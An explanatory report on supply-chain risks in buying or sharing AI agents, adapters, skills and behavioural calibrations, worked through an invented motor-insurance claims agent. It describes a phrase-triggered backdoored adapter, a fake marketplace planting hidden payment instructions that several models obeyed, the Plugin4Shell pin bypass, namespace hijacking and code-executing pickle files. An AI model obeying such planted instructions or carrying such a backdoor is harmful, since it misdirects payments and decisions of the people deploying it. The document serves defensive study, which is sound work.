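# Supply-chain risks when organisations buy or share pretrained and calibrated AI agents

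## What is traded and what the buyer takes on trust

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, use tools, observe the results and continue. An organisation can rent a finished agent from a supplier, download a model and the files that specialise it, or obtain single parts, such as written instructions for one kind of task, and add them to a system it already runs. In each case, something made outside the organisation starts to influence its decisions, and the people responsible for those decisions usually did not help make it.

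Ordinary software already carries supply-chain risk, because a program's author may be careless or dishonest, or someone may alter the program before it reaches the buyer. Agents carry the same risk in their code and add another. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from training, which produces billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program. A buyer can have the complete file, verify every byte, and still not know how the agent will handle an unusual case.

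An artefact here is anything that passes from one organisation to another and affects the agent. The seller supplies it, the marketplace lists it and the buyer deploys it. These terms apply even when no money changes hands, which is often the case.

### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model plans. The harness runs a loop that turns the model's output into an action, carries out the action and feeds the result back so that the model can plan the next step. It can also halt the loop at chosen points until a person approves. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools, memory and services. Microsoft's *AI on Azure*, a guide for developers, similarly describes software around the model that has to retrieve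 information, call tools, handle users' identities, moderate content and recover when another service fails.

These parts can come from different sellers, and a fault in any of them can cause the same bad action. If an agent pays a fraudulent claim, the cause may be the model's weights, a sentence in its instructions, a tool that returned the wrong record, or a harness that skipped an approval.

For example, an insurer might buy an agent to handle motor claims. The agent is built on an open base model, a general model that anyone can download. A vendor supplies an adapter, a small file of weight changes, which it trained on a different insurer's past claims. The vendor also supplies a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before every case) and two skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. One skill covers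 reading repair estimates and the other covers letters to claimants. The agent also comes with a threshold for automatic approval. It pays any claim whose estimated chance of fraud is below 20% and passes the rest to a human adjuster.

The case is invented and slightly ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurance companies among others in mid-2026, found that firms mostly limit their outward-facing agents to narrow, high-volume work, such as turning submitted documents into structured data. An agent that pays claims has more latitude, but the insurer could obtain all its parts today.

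### What the buyer can inspect, alter or only call

| Artefact | What the buyer can inspect | What the buyer can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent, which the seller runs | Its answers and visible actions only; the buyer calls it over a network | Whatever settings the seller exposes |
| Packaged agent, which the buyer runs | Its version and network traffic; its contents if the packaging and licence allow | Its permissions and surroundings; its contents if the licence allows |
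| Model weights | Every number, though the numbers do not reveal behaviour | Everything, by further training |
| Adapter | Every number, and so the exact change to the base model | Everything; the buyer can also weaken or remove it |
| Training traces | Every record, in readable form | The records, which affects only later training |
| Instructions | Every word | Every word |
| Settings | Every value | Every value |
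| Skills | All text and scripts in the package, but not what a script may fetch later | All text and scripts |

A marketplace may offer the same agent in either of the first two forms. The seller guide from AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes delivery through an API, where the buyer sends requests to software that runs elsewhere, from delivery in a container, a bundle of software that the buyer runs itself. The buyer of a hosted agent has to trust the seller more, because the seller can replace the model after the buyer has tested it, and the acceptance tests then no longer describe the agent in use. A container stays the same until the buyer updates it, unless the software inside calls a model hosted elsewhere, as many agents do.

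Training traces are records of past cases and the steps an agent or person took in them. They would give the buyer the best view of what a model learned, but sellers seldom share them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. "Open" usually means that the weights can be downloaded. The insurer is in an even weaker position with the adapter, because the traces behind it are claims from another company's customers, and that company has good reasons, including privacy law, not to share them.

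Readable artefacts are easier to judge, but reading them shows only what the seller wrote, not how it will affect a model's behaviour. The insurer's staff can read the system prompt in ten minutes and delete a line they dislike. But a line such as "give long-standing customers the benefit of the doubt" may barely affect one model and make another far too lenient.

### How a small file changes a large model

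Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2021. A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) adjusts every entry of a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the person doing the training chooses it, usually somewhere between 4 and 64. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.)

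If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536, so the pair holds 131,072, which is 1/128 (about 0.8%) of the original. Suppose the insurer's base model has 32 layers and the vendor adapts four such matrices in each. The adapter then has 128 pairs and about 16.8 million numbers in all, as many as one original matrix. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 34 megabytes, while a base model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Adapters are therefore quick to train and easy to share, and an organisation can keep a dozen of them alongside one base model.

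BA is a change to the base model's weights, W, so its effect depends on the W it is added to. If the vendor trained BA against one version of the base model and the insurer adds it to another, the result is a model that nobody has tested. A seller can also add BA to W in advance and ship the result, W', as an ordinary full-size file. A buyer who has the original W at the same precision can subtract it from W' to recover the change, but a buyer who does not know which W the seller started from cannot.

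A small adapter file can have a large effect on an agent's decisions. For example, a 34-megabyte adapter can change "refer to an adjuster" to "pay". Rank 16 limits each matrix's update to sixteen independent directions but doesn't limit the size of the update along them, and changes in early layers carry through all the later ones.

### Fine-tuned priors and two meanings of calibration

A fine-tuned prior is the set of expectations about cases and actions that an agent has learned from the seller's data and brings to the buyer's. A sum shows what it can do. Say that 2% of claims were fraudulent at the insurer whose records trained the adapter, and that 6% are at the insurer that bought it. A claim arrives with a feature ten times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten:

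- At the seller's source, 2 : 98 becomes 20 : 98, a 17% chance of fraud.
- At the buyer, 6 : 94 becomes 60 : 94, a 39% chance of fraud.

With the threshold at 20%, an agent that carries over the old expectation pays the claim, while one with the right expectation for the new insurer would send it to an adjuster. Training on one insurer's cases can push a language model's judgements in this direction, even though the model does not do this calculation step by step and nobody can look up the 2% in the adapter.

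A behavioural calibration is an adjustment to how an agent acts, such as a change to its caution, tone, thresholds for action or rules for escalating cases. How the buyer can change it depends on whether it is in the weights, the instructions or the settings. The insurer can change the 20% threshold in a moment. But if the agent accepts the first repair estimate without asking for another because of a habit that came with the adapter, the insurer may not notice, and would probably have to write an instruction against it or retrain the agent.

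Statisticians use the word calibration for something else, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every level of confidence p,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

so that about 900 of every 1,000 answers to which it gives 90% confidence turn out right. An agent can have this property and still behave badly, for example by stating correctly that it is 60% sure and then paying anyway. It can also lack the property and do little harm, if it sends every case to a person.

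For the insurer, the threshold involves both meanings of "calibrated". "Pay below 20%" is a behavioural rule, but it works as intended only if one in five of the buyer's own claims that score 20% is fraudulent. In the calculation above, a score of 17% corresponds to a true rate of 39%. The vendor could advertise the agent as well calibrated, show accurate figures from the first insurer, and still be wrong about the second. A buyer who sees "calibrated" in a listing should ask which meaning the seller intends and whose data the claim is based on.

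### Where the trade takes place

The consultancy Deloitte likens an agent marketplace to an app store for enterprises. It distinguishes external marketplaces, which a third party runs, from internal ones, where a company offers its own staff agents it has already vetted. External marketplaces have grown fast. AWS opened a section for agents and tools in its marketplace in July 2025. *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026), an article in a series that the news site SiliconANGLE produces with AWS, reports that AWS expected 50 partners at launch, got 900, and had passed 3,400 listings a year later. Those listings include both agents, which AWS defines as software that pursues goals independently, and agent tools, which it defines as components that extend an agent.

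Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, launched AgentExchange in March 2025. Salesforce (2025) said it offered hundreds of ready-made "actions, topics, and templates" from partners, which are parts of agents. In 2026 the company merged it with two older app stores. According to Techzine, the merged catalogue has over 10,000 Salesforce apps, over 2,600 apps for the messaging service Slack, and more than 1,000 agents, sub-agents, tools and MCP servers (programs that give agents access to data and tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol). Salesforce (2026) said at the Japanese launch that customers can install the third-party agents and parts in a few clicks from within the tool they use to build their own agents.

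Microsoft merged its two stores in September 2025, and Futurum's *Microsoft Reimagines Marketplace* reports that the merged store had over 3,000 AI apps and agents at launch. Microsoft promises that these are provisioned under the same governance and security controls as the rest of its cloud. This is useful, but it does not cover what a seller trained into the model.

Buyers add their own reviews, but these too look mostly at the company behind the product. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that one security review can check a vendor against 50 to 60 requirements, with evidence such as an outside auditor's report on the vendor's security controls. An insurer could check every requirement without learning anything about how the adapter scores a claim. Buyers are also under pressure to hurry. In a June 2026 survey that Shao cites, 39% of business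 software buyers named IT security reviews as the largest source of delay after they had chosen a vendor. AWS now lets customers give their own agents a budget and allow them to complete some purchases without a person.

Hugging Face, the largest open model hub, lets anyone publish models, adapters and datasets. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn report, lists more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are small hosted applications. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A flaw in one of those models would reach a great many buyers at once, in identical form.

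Most of the evidence also comes from the hubs, because researchers study what they can download, which means models and adapters on hubs and skills in public registries. They can rarely take apart a commercial agent. They have hardly studied trade in behavioural calibrations, partly because sellers usually include a calibration in an agent, a template or an adapter and seldom offer it on its own. Findings about shared adapters apply fairly directly to a calibration delivered as an adapter, but they are at best a loose analogy for one that consists of a prompt and three numbers in a settings file.

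### Four ways for harm to enter

A dishonest vendor could deliberately train the insurer's adapter to approve any claim that contains a certain phrase, a backdoor that has no effect until the phrase appears. The file would still be the one the vendor published, with a valid signature and perhaps a truthful record of how the vendor made it. Authenticity checks would therefore not detect the backdoor. The insurer has to rely on testing the agent, limiting what it can do, and knowing whom to sue, though on an open hub it may know only the seller's user name.

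An honest vendor can pass on damage it doesn't know about. It may have downloaded its base model from a third party's converted copy, or trained on records into which somebody had slipped bad examples. Such intermediaries are common. Hugging Face found that developers without an institutional affiliation rose from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and many of them compress, adapt and republish other people's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on the hub, traced fine-tuned models back to their parents and found extensive family trees. Large companies also adapt other developers' models. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a news report on the hub's summer figures. This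 reuse is not a sign of compromise, but the name on a listing is often not the name of whoever trained most of the model, and the buyer can infer little about the earlier steps from the vendor's good faith.

Tampering can also happen after the seller has finished. An attacker might take over the vendor's account and upload a new version of a skill, or break into the marketplace and swap a file. Cryptography helps most against this kind of tampering. The insurer computes a short fingerprint of the file it received and compares it with one that the vendor published through a separate channel. This check takes little effort and is almost certain to reveal such a change, but it doesn't work for a hosted agent because the buyer has no file to compare.

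Sometimes nobody has done anything wrong. The adapter reflects the first insurer's customers, fraud rate and habits about whom to believe, and the vendor's test results are accurate for that insurer. A scan finds no malicious code because there is none. Only trials on the buyer's own claims, with outcomes the buyer already knows, would expose the difference between 17% and 39%. I expect this to be the most common problem in trading calibrations, since it needs no attacker, but nobody has measured how often it occurs.

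All of these may first appear in the insurer's accounts as a rise in payments that an adjuster would have refused. To tell them apart, the insurer needs the exact base model, the adapter as the vendor published it, and the version of each skill that was running at the time. It is much easier to ask for these at purchase than after the losses.

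## Establishing where an agent came from and what it contains

The insurer has to know exactly which claims agent it has before testing it. It identifies the publisher, obtains a list of components, checks the signatures on them, fixes the exact versions and traces the base model, adapter and data that went into the listed agent. It follows this order because a buyer who doesn't know whose signature to expect learns little from checking one.

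### The name on the listing

A model's identifier on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's name, and most software needs only this identifier to download the model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that when a publisher deleted its account, an attacker or anyone else could register the publisher's name and upload a different model under the old identifier. Every program that still contained the identifier would then download the replacement.

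When an attacker takes over an old account name, the attack is harder to notice if the models were first transferred to another account. Suppose a small company sells its business and moves its models to the new owner's account. The hub redirects requests for the old identifier, so customers' systems keep working. If the company then deletes its old account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and customers receive the attacker's model without any interruption. Without a transfer, customers' systems fail after the deletion until the attacker supplies a replacement, and the failure may prompt somebody to investigate.

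Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried the method on two commercial catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which still offered models from publishers who had left Hugging Face. On each platform, the researchers took over an abandoned name, uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own server, and gained access to the environment where the cloud service ran the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for abandoned models and blocking their deployment. These tests show that the method works, but not how often criminals use it.

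Names often become available for someone else to claim. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) recorded 5,069 deletions of hosted AI apps on Hugging Face in 30 days of 2025. It also found nine outside websites that still embedded a deleted app whose address an attacker could take over.

The insurer should therefore get the vendor's account name from the vendor itself, through a contact it already trusts. This also protects it against lookalike accounts, such as the fake OpenAI repository in the next section. It should check the base model's publisher too, since the vendor may have referred to the base model by name alone. If a request for one publisher's model leads to another publisher, the insurer should find out why. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano advise scanning a model and then copying it to storage the organisation controls, so that nothing that happens to the name later can affect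 the copy.

### The bill of materials

A bill of materials is a structured list of a system's components, with their suppliers and versions. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published the minimum elements of such a list for an AI system. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the announcement by the French agency ANSSI, lists faster response to vulnerabilities and breaches among the main benefits. The 50 elements are voluntary and grouped into seven clusters. The right-hand column below fills in a few of them for the insurer's imaginary agent.

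| Cluster (number of elements) | What the elements record | Specimen entries |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Who wrote the list, when, with which tool and at what stage; the author's signature | Author: the vendor. Written after the build. Signed |
| System-level properties (9) | The system's name, producer, version, components and purpose; how data moves through it | Motor Claims Agent 2.3: base model, adapter, harness, two skills. For insurance claims |
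| Models (13) | Each model's producer, version, hash, licence, architecture, training methods, limitations and ancestry | Base model: 8 billion parameters, outside developer, hash 7c90… Adapter: LoRA, rank 16, supervised fine-tuning by the vendor, hash 9f2c… |
| Dataset properties (10) | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity, statistics, hash and licence | Adapter: 210,000 closed claims from one insurer, personal data, 2% fraudulent, hash b3d5… Base model: unknown |
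| Infrastructure (2) | The software and hardware that the system runs on | Container image 5.1. No hardware list |
| Security properties (4) | Security controls, certifications, the producer's security policy, known vulnerabilities | Input filter, access by role. No certification |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security measurements; operational figures such as uptime | 99.9% uptime. No robustness test |

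The elements cover fine-tuning history fairly well. The producer entry for a model can list every company that helped pretrain or fine-tune it. The model description includes the model's lineage, meaning the earlier model it came from, and the training properties include the stages and methods of fine-tuning. The dataset description shows whether the producer used the data for fine-tuning, and the provenance entry covers collection, cleaning and labelling.

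For this insurer, the most useful entry may be the dataset's statistical properties. If 6% of an insurer's claims are fraudulent and the dataset is listed as "2% fraudulent", the insurer can see the mismatch before it tests any claims. But the G7 group asks for statistics only "when relevant", and its examples are quantities such as the mean and variance, so a vendor could omit the fraud rate and still follow the guidance.

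None of the 50 elements covers behavioural settings such as a system prompt, an approval threshold or a rule for escalating cases. A vendor could mention them among the system's components, but the list would be complete without them, and it would then look the same whether the agent paid claims below 20% or below 60%. The working group considered an element for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements.

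The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from an industry group, goes further on both counts. For training data, it recommends a manifest with exact versions, points of origin, content hashes, token counts and every preprocessing step, and it recommends equally careful records for fine-tuning data, base models and LoRA adapters. For a deployed application, it recommends recording the configuration of every filter and listing the tools, plugins and outside systems the model can reach. The insurer could add an annex along these lines to the G7 list, with a hash of the system prompt, the version of each skill, and the value of each threshold and the date it was last changed. In most purchases, this annex would be the only written record of the behavioural calibration.

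The list's accuracy also depends on who wrote it. The vendor did not make the base model and probably copied the entries about it from the developer's public description, so the vendor's signature does not make those entries more accurate. The G7 group tells authors to mark a version or hash they lack as unknown, and a buyer should treat a few such entries as a good sign.

Some vendors will supply an ordinary software list instead. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), an update by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners abroad, applies to all software, including AI, and now lists a hash of each component among the minimum elements. However, elements specific to AI are outside its scope, so a list can meet it in full and contain nothing about training.

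### What a hash, a signature and a build record prove

A file's fingerprint is technically called a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the 34-megabyte adapter produces an unrelated hash, and making a second file with the same hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If the hash the insurer calculates matches the one in the bill of materials, the insurer has the same bytes as whoever wrote the bill, but it does not learn who that was. An attacker who can replace the adapter on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it too.

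A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The vendor keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. It computes

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

and the insurer checks that

Verify(public key, H(file), s) = true

where H is the hash function. In practice only the private key can produce an s that passes, so the signature proves that somebody with that key signed precisely this file. The proof is worthless if the insurer has the wrong public key, or if a thief has the private one.

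A signed build record describes how a file was made. For the adapter, it might list the hashes of the base model, dataset and training script, the hash of the resulting adapter, and the service that ran the job and signed the record. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) names the main tools: in-toto and Sigstore for making and signing such records, and SLSA, a framework that sorts build processes into levels of maturity. The signature proves that the service issued the record. To confirm that the record is accurate, the insurer would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and often doesn't produce an identical file.

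A build record can also have gaps. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an insider who alters a checkpoint, a saved state of a partly trained model, and then forces training to restart from it. A record of only the first inputs and the final output would not show this. The coalition therefore recommends that trainers sign each checkpoint and verify it before they continue.

An adapter with a backdoor, or one built in good faith with the wrong fraud rate, can pass all three checks. The checks compare only bytes and statements about bytes, so they don't show how the agent will behave when its weights process a particular insurance claim. They are still worth doing first because they let the insurer link what it learns later, from its own tests or other buyers' warnings, to a specific file.

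### Signing a whole model

A model usually comes as a folder of files, and an attacker needs to change only one. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a specification that covers the folder as a unit. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

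1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including weights, configuration and, if the publisher wishes, datasets.
2. It writes the hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest once and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. The buyer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature against the key or identity that the buyer expects.

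The publisher can sign with a company certificate, a bare key or Sigstore's "keyless" method. In keyless signing, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. *Sentry* (2025) describes the resulting package, which contains a statement with the hash, an envelope with the signature, and the material needed to verify it, and is backed by a public log. The insurer has to state which account it expects. If it accepts any valid signature, an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and pass the check.

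A signature protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the files that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings, so anyone with access can still edit those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevented the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this, according to the paper. This omission would be serious for the insurer, because the system prompt and the 20% threshold are in the templates and settings.

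Signatures are harder to use when the model changes. Buyers often run a quantised version, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Its hash differs from the original's, so the original signature does not cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) takes its title from this difference between the signed model and the one in use. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each transformation needs a new hash and a new signature, and that a single signature does not suit a model with several contributors. The insurer's agent has at least two, the base model's developer and the vendor, and the insurer becomes another if it compresses the model.

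Publishers have adopted signing unevenly. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle, Google's data science hub, as another platform that has integrated the specification. There seems to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face.

Signature checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's NIM software compares checksums automatically, but customers who want to verify the signature must install and run a separate tool. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* likewise found that enforcement at download remains manual. Red Hat ships the closest automatic check it identified, an add-on that verifies a model before the software around it starts. A buyer could therefore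 own a properly signed model for years without anyone checking the signature.

### A registry without signatures

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) examined what happens when there is no signature. CoralOS, a server that coordinates several agents, fetches agent definitions from an online marketplace. Each definition includes the agent's description, documentation and default option values. The CoralOS client accepted whatever the marketplace returned without checking a signature or comparing a hash.

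Louck set up a fake marketplace that supplied agent definitions with hidden instructions, such as sending a payment to the attacker's account. The platform accepted them every time, as expected, because it does not check definitions. Whether an agent then obeyed depended on its model. In 1,440 trials with eight models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral followed the instruction 99–100% of the time and GPT-4o 68%, while two Claude models and Gemini Pro never did. These models are all old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. A better model would not fix the missing check, which is a fault in the platform. To exploit it, an attacker would have to control the marketplace's server or divert traffic on its way there.

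The default options deserve more attention than the percentages. A capable model may recognise and refuse an instruction to redirect a payment, but if someone has raised a default approval threshold from 20% to 60%, there is no instruction to refuse. Louck tested planted text, not altered thresholds, but both would arrive in the same unsigned file. An altered threshold is the closest case in this section to tampering with a traded behavioural calibration.

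Louck proposes that the registry sign every response, together with the time and a single-use number, so that an attacker cannot replay an old one. A filter in front of the agent then blocks anything unsigned. This defence stopped the fake marketplace, and verifying a signature took about 0.21 milliseconds. Someone who stole the registry's key could still sign false definitions, so Louck suggests having both the publisher and the registry sign, or recording each signature in a public log.

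### Pinning a version, and checking that the pin held

A publisher can change an artefact after the insurer has approved it. The section on instructions and skills describes skills that were altered this way. The usual defence is to pin the version. Git, the version-control system behind most hubs, gives each commit, or snapshot of a project, a 40-character hash. Saraf and Balassiano recommend adding this hash to the download command so that the software fetches that snapshot and ignores later ones.

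In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents did not make sure of this. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes the flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four install plugins from marketplaces, and a careful marketplace reviews a plugin at one commit and pins it there. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how an attacker gets past the pin:

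1. The attacker, who controls the plugin's repository, creates a branch (a named line of development) and gives it the 40 characters of the pinned commit as its name.
2. The attacker puts malicious code on this branch and makes it the default.
3. The coding agent requests the pinned commit. Git finds a branch and a commit that answer to the same name, and prefers the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports a clean installation of the reviewed version.

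Gemini CLI had a variant of the same fault, involving a branch called FETCH_HEAD. In every case the code ran with the permissions of the employee who used the agent, and nobody had to click on anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) adds that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could also have replaced harmless plugins that people had installed long before.

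The repair takes one line of code. After fetching the files, the agent checks with Git which commit is on the disk and stops if it differs from the pin. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixed versions. By 21 September Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. AIR has an interest in the story because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says the flaw did not affect, but the two companies' fixes support its account. AIR also argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the agent interprets the pin on the buyer's machine.

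A version number in a report is therefore weak evidence for the insurer. The insurer should compute the hashes of the installed files itself and compare them with those it recorded at review. This would have exposed the Plugin4Shell substitution, whatever Git or the agent reported. For a hosted agent, the insurer can only ask the seller to announce each new version.

### Tracing the base model and the data

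Buyers do not always ask what a model was derived from. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey about Hugging Face, asked people what was critical when they chose a model to reuse. Disclosure of the base model was named by 48.8% of those who also publish models, second only to size. Among those who only use models, documentation quality came second, at 37.5%.

If the vendor names a base model and ships the adapter merged into it, the insurer can test the claim by subtracting the named model's weights from the shipped ones. Apart from rounding errors, the difference in each adapted matrix should have a rank of at most 16, and all other matrices should be identical. Differences of a much higher rank, or changes in layers the vendor claims it did not change, mean the vendor started from another base or did more training than it disclosed.

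A vendor may also not name the base model. Statistical tests can then help establish whether the agent's model derives from a known one, because fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights. The order of the units in a network's layer is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connections does not change the output. Two models that started from separate random numbers would therefore share an order only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. The test measures how similar the units in corresponding positions are, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and measures again. If the original order gives a higher similarity than all of 9,999 shuffles, the probability of such a result between unrelated models is 1 in 10,000. The test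 correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models. A dishonest seller could shuffle the units before release, so the paper also presents a version that first matches them up again.

The buyer of a hosted agent can examine only its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test in which the vendor's model, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated models all receive the same prompts. The tester then compares how often the vendor's model gives the same answer as each of the others. If it chose the same next word as the suspected parent on 640 of 1,000 prompts, and the same word as the most similar unrelated model on 520, the gap would be about 5.5 standard errors, far more than chance would produce.

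In trials with more than 600 models, this test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. Of every 100 models that it labelled as derived from a given parent, five to ten were not, and it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 that were. The insurer might get worse results, because the models in the trials had at most 4 billion parameters and a finished agent, with its own system prompt and tools, may not answer as its underlying model would alone. Precision also depends on how plausible the suspected parent is, so a buyer who compares an agent with a hundred unlikely parents will get more false matches than one who has good reason to suspect a single model. The insurer can use a match to identify which published warnings and licence terms probably apply, but not to find out what the seller's own training added.

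Neither test identifies the claims the vendor used to train the adapter, so the insurer depends on the vendor's account. The dataset hash in the bill of materials allows a partial check, and the vendor can publish it without revealing the records. If the two companies later have a dispute, an auditor can hash the dataset the vendor hands over and check whether the result matches the listed hash. The auditor would still have to take the vendor's word that it trained the adapter on that dataset.

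## Checking the files for code that runs on loading

The insurer has to open the vendor's files to compare the vendor's weights with a base model's. In some formats, opening a file also runs any code its author put in it, with the permissions of whoever opened it. The insurer should therefore check for such code before doing anything else with the files.

### How a model file can contain a program

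A running model exists in the computer's memory as Python objects, such as matrices and lists of layers. To share it, the developer's software turns these objects into a string of bytes, and the buyer's software rebuilds them. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle, and PyTorch, the main library for training models, has long relied on it.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Most of the instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to a list. But one kind fetches a function by name from the software on the buyer's machine, and another calls that function with values from the file. A harmless model file needs both, for example to call the PyTorch function that rebuilds a matrix. An attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands.

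Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless demonstration in which opening a file prints a taunt and then returns the data the user expected. A buyer could likewise receive a working model and never notice that other code had run first. Python's *pickle* documentation warns users never to open pickle data that could have come from an untrusted source.

Buyers still come across pickle files. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories (project folders) that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Developers of new models seem to be moving away from pickle, though the two samples differ too much to give a rate of decline. Older repositories often keep the pickle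 file after the publisher has added a safer copy, so a buyer may download both.

### Formats that hold only numbers

The usual alternative is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed so that people could share weights without sharing code. It is now the default on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The specification, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, divides a file into three parts. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, which lists each matrix's name, number type, dimensions and position in plain text. The rest of the file contains the numbers. Loading software copies the numbers into matrices of the listed sizes, and the format has no instruction for calling a function.

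The insurer can check some of this by hand. Its adapter should contain 128 pairs of thin matrices, or 256 in all. Each matrix has 65,536 two-byte numbers, so it takes 131,072 bytes. The header entry for the first one might give its type as F16, its shape as 16 × 4,096 and its position as bytes 0 to 131,072. The specification forbids gaps between matrices, so the file should contain 8 bytes, plus the header, plus exactly 33,554,432 bytes for the matrices. A different total would mean that the vendor had used a different rank or adapted different layers from those it stated.

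The security company Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the company found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The developers fixed the less serious flaws it found.

A buyer who can get only a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which calls only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. However, Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle files, about 15%, contained a model that this loader would reject. Some libraries turn off the restriction so that such models still work, and their users may not know this.

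The restricted loader has also had a serious flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how a malicious file could corrupt memory and possibly run code in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0. The current manual page, PyTorch's *torch.load*, still advises users never to load data from an untrusted source, even with the restriction on. A restricted loader is useful as a second barrier, but it is not a good reason to accept a pickle file from an untrusted source.

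### What a file scanner looks for

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and lists the functions the file would fetch. It then compares those functions with a list of approved ones, a list of dangerous ones, or both. Hugging Face runs this scan on uploaded pickle files, and its *Malware Scanning* explains that an antivirus program also checks every file at each change. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean the file passed. Harmful files have passed such scanners, and Hugging Face describes its own as "not 100% foolproof".

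False alarms are a bigger burden in daily work. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on about 700 harmless files, most of which had no scan result on the hub. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 25.4% of those it could read. Fickling flagged 99.6%, because its list of approved functions is very short. ModelScan flagged only 4.2% but failed to scan about 30% of the files. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the harmless files "unsafe", and all three scanners flagged every one of them. The researchers inspected these 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that use a legitimate function that attackers also use.

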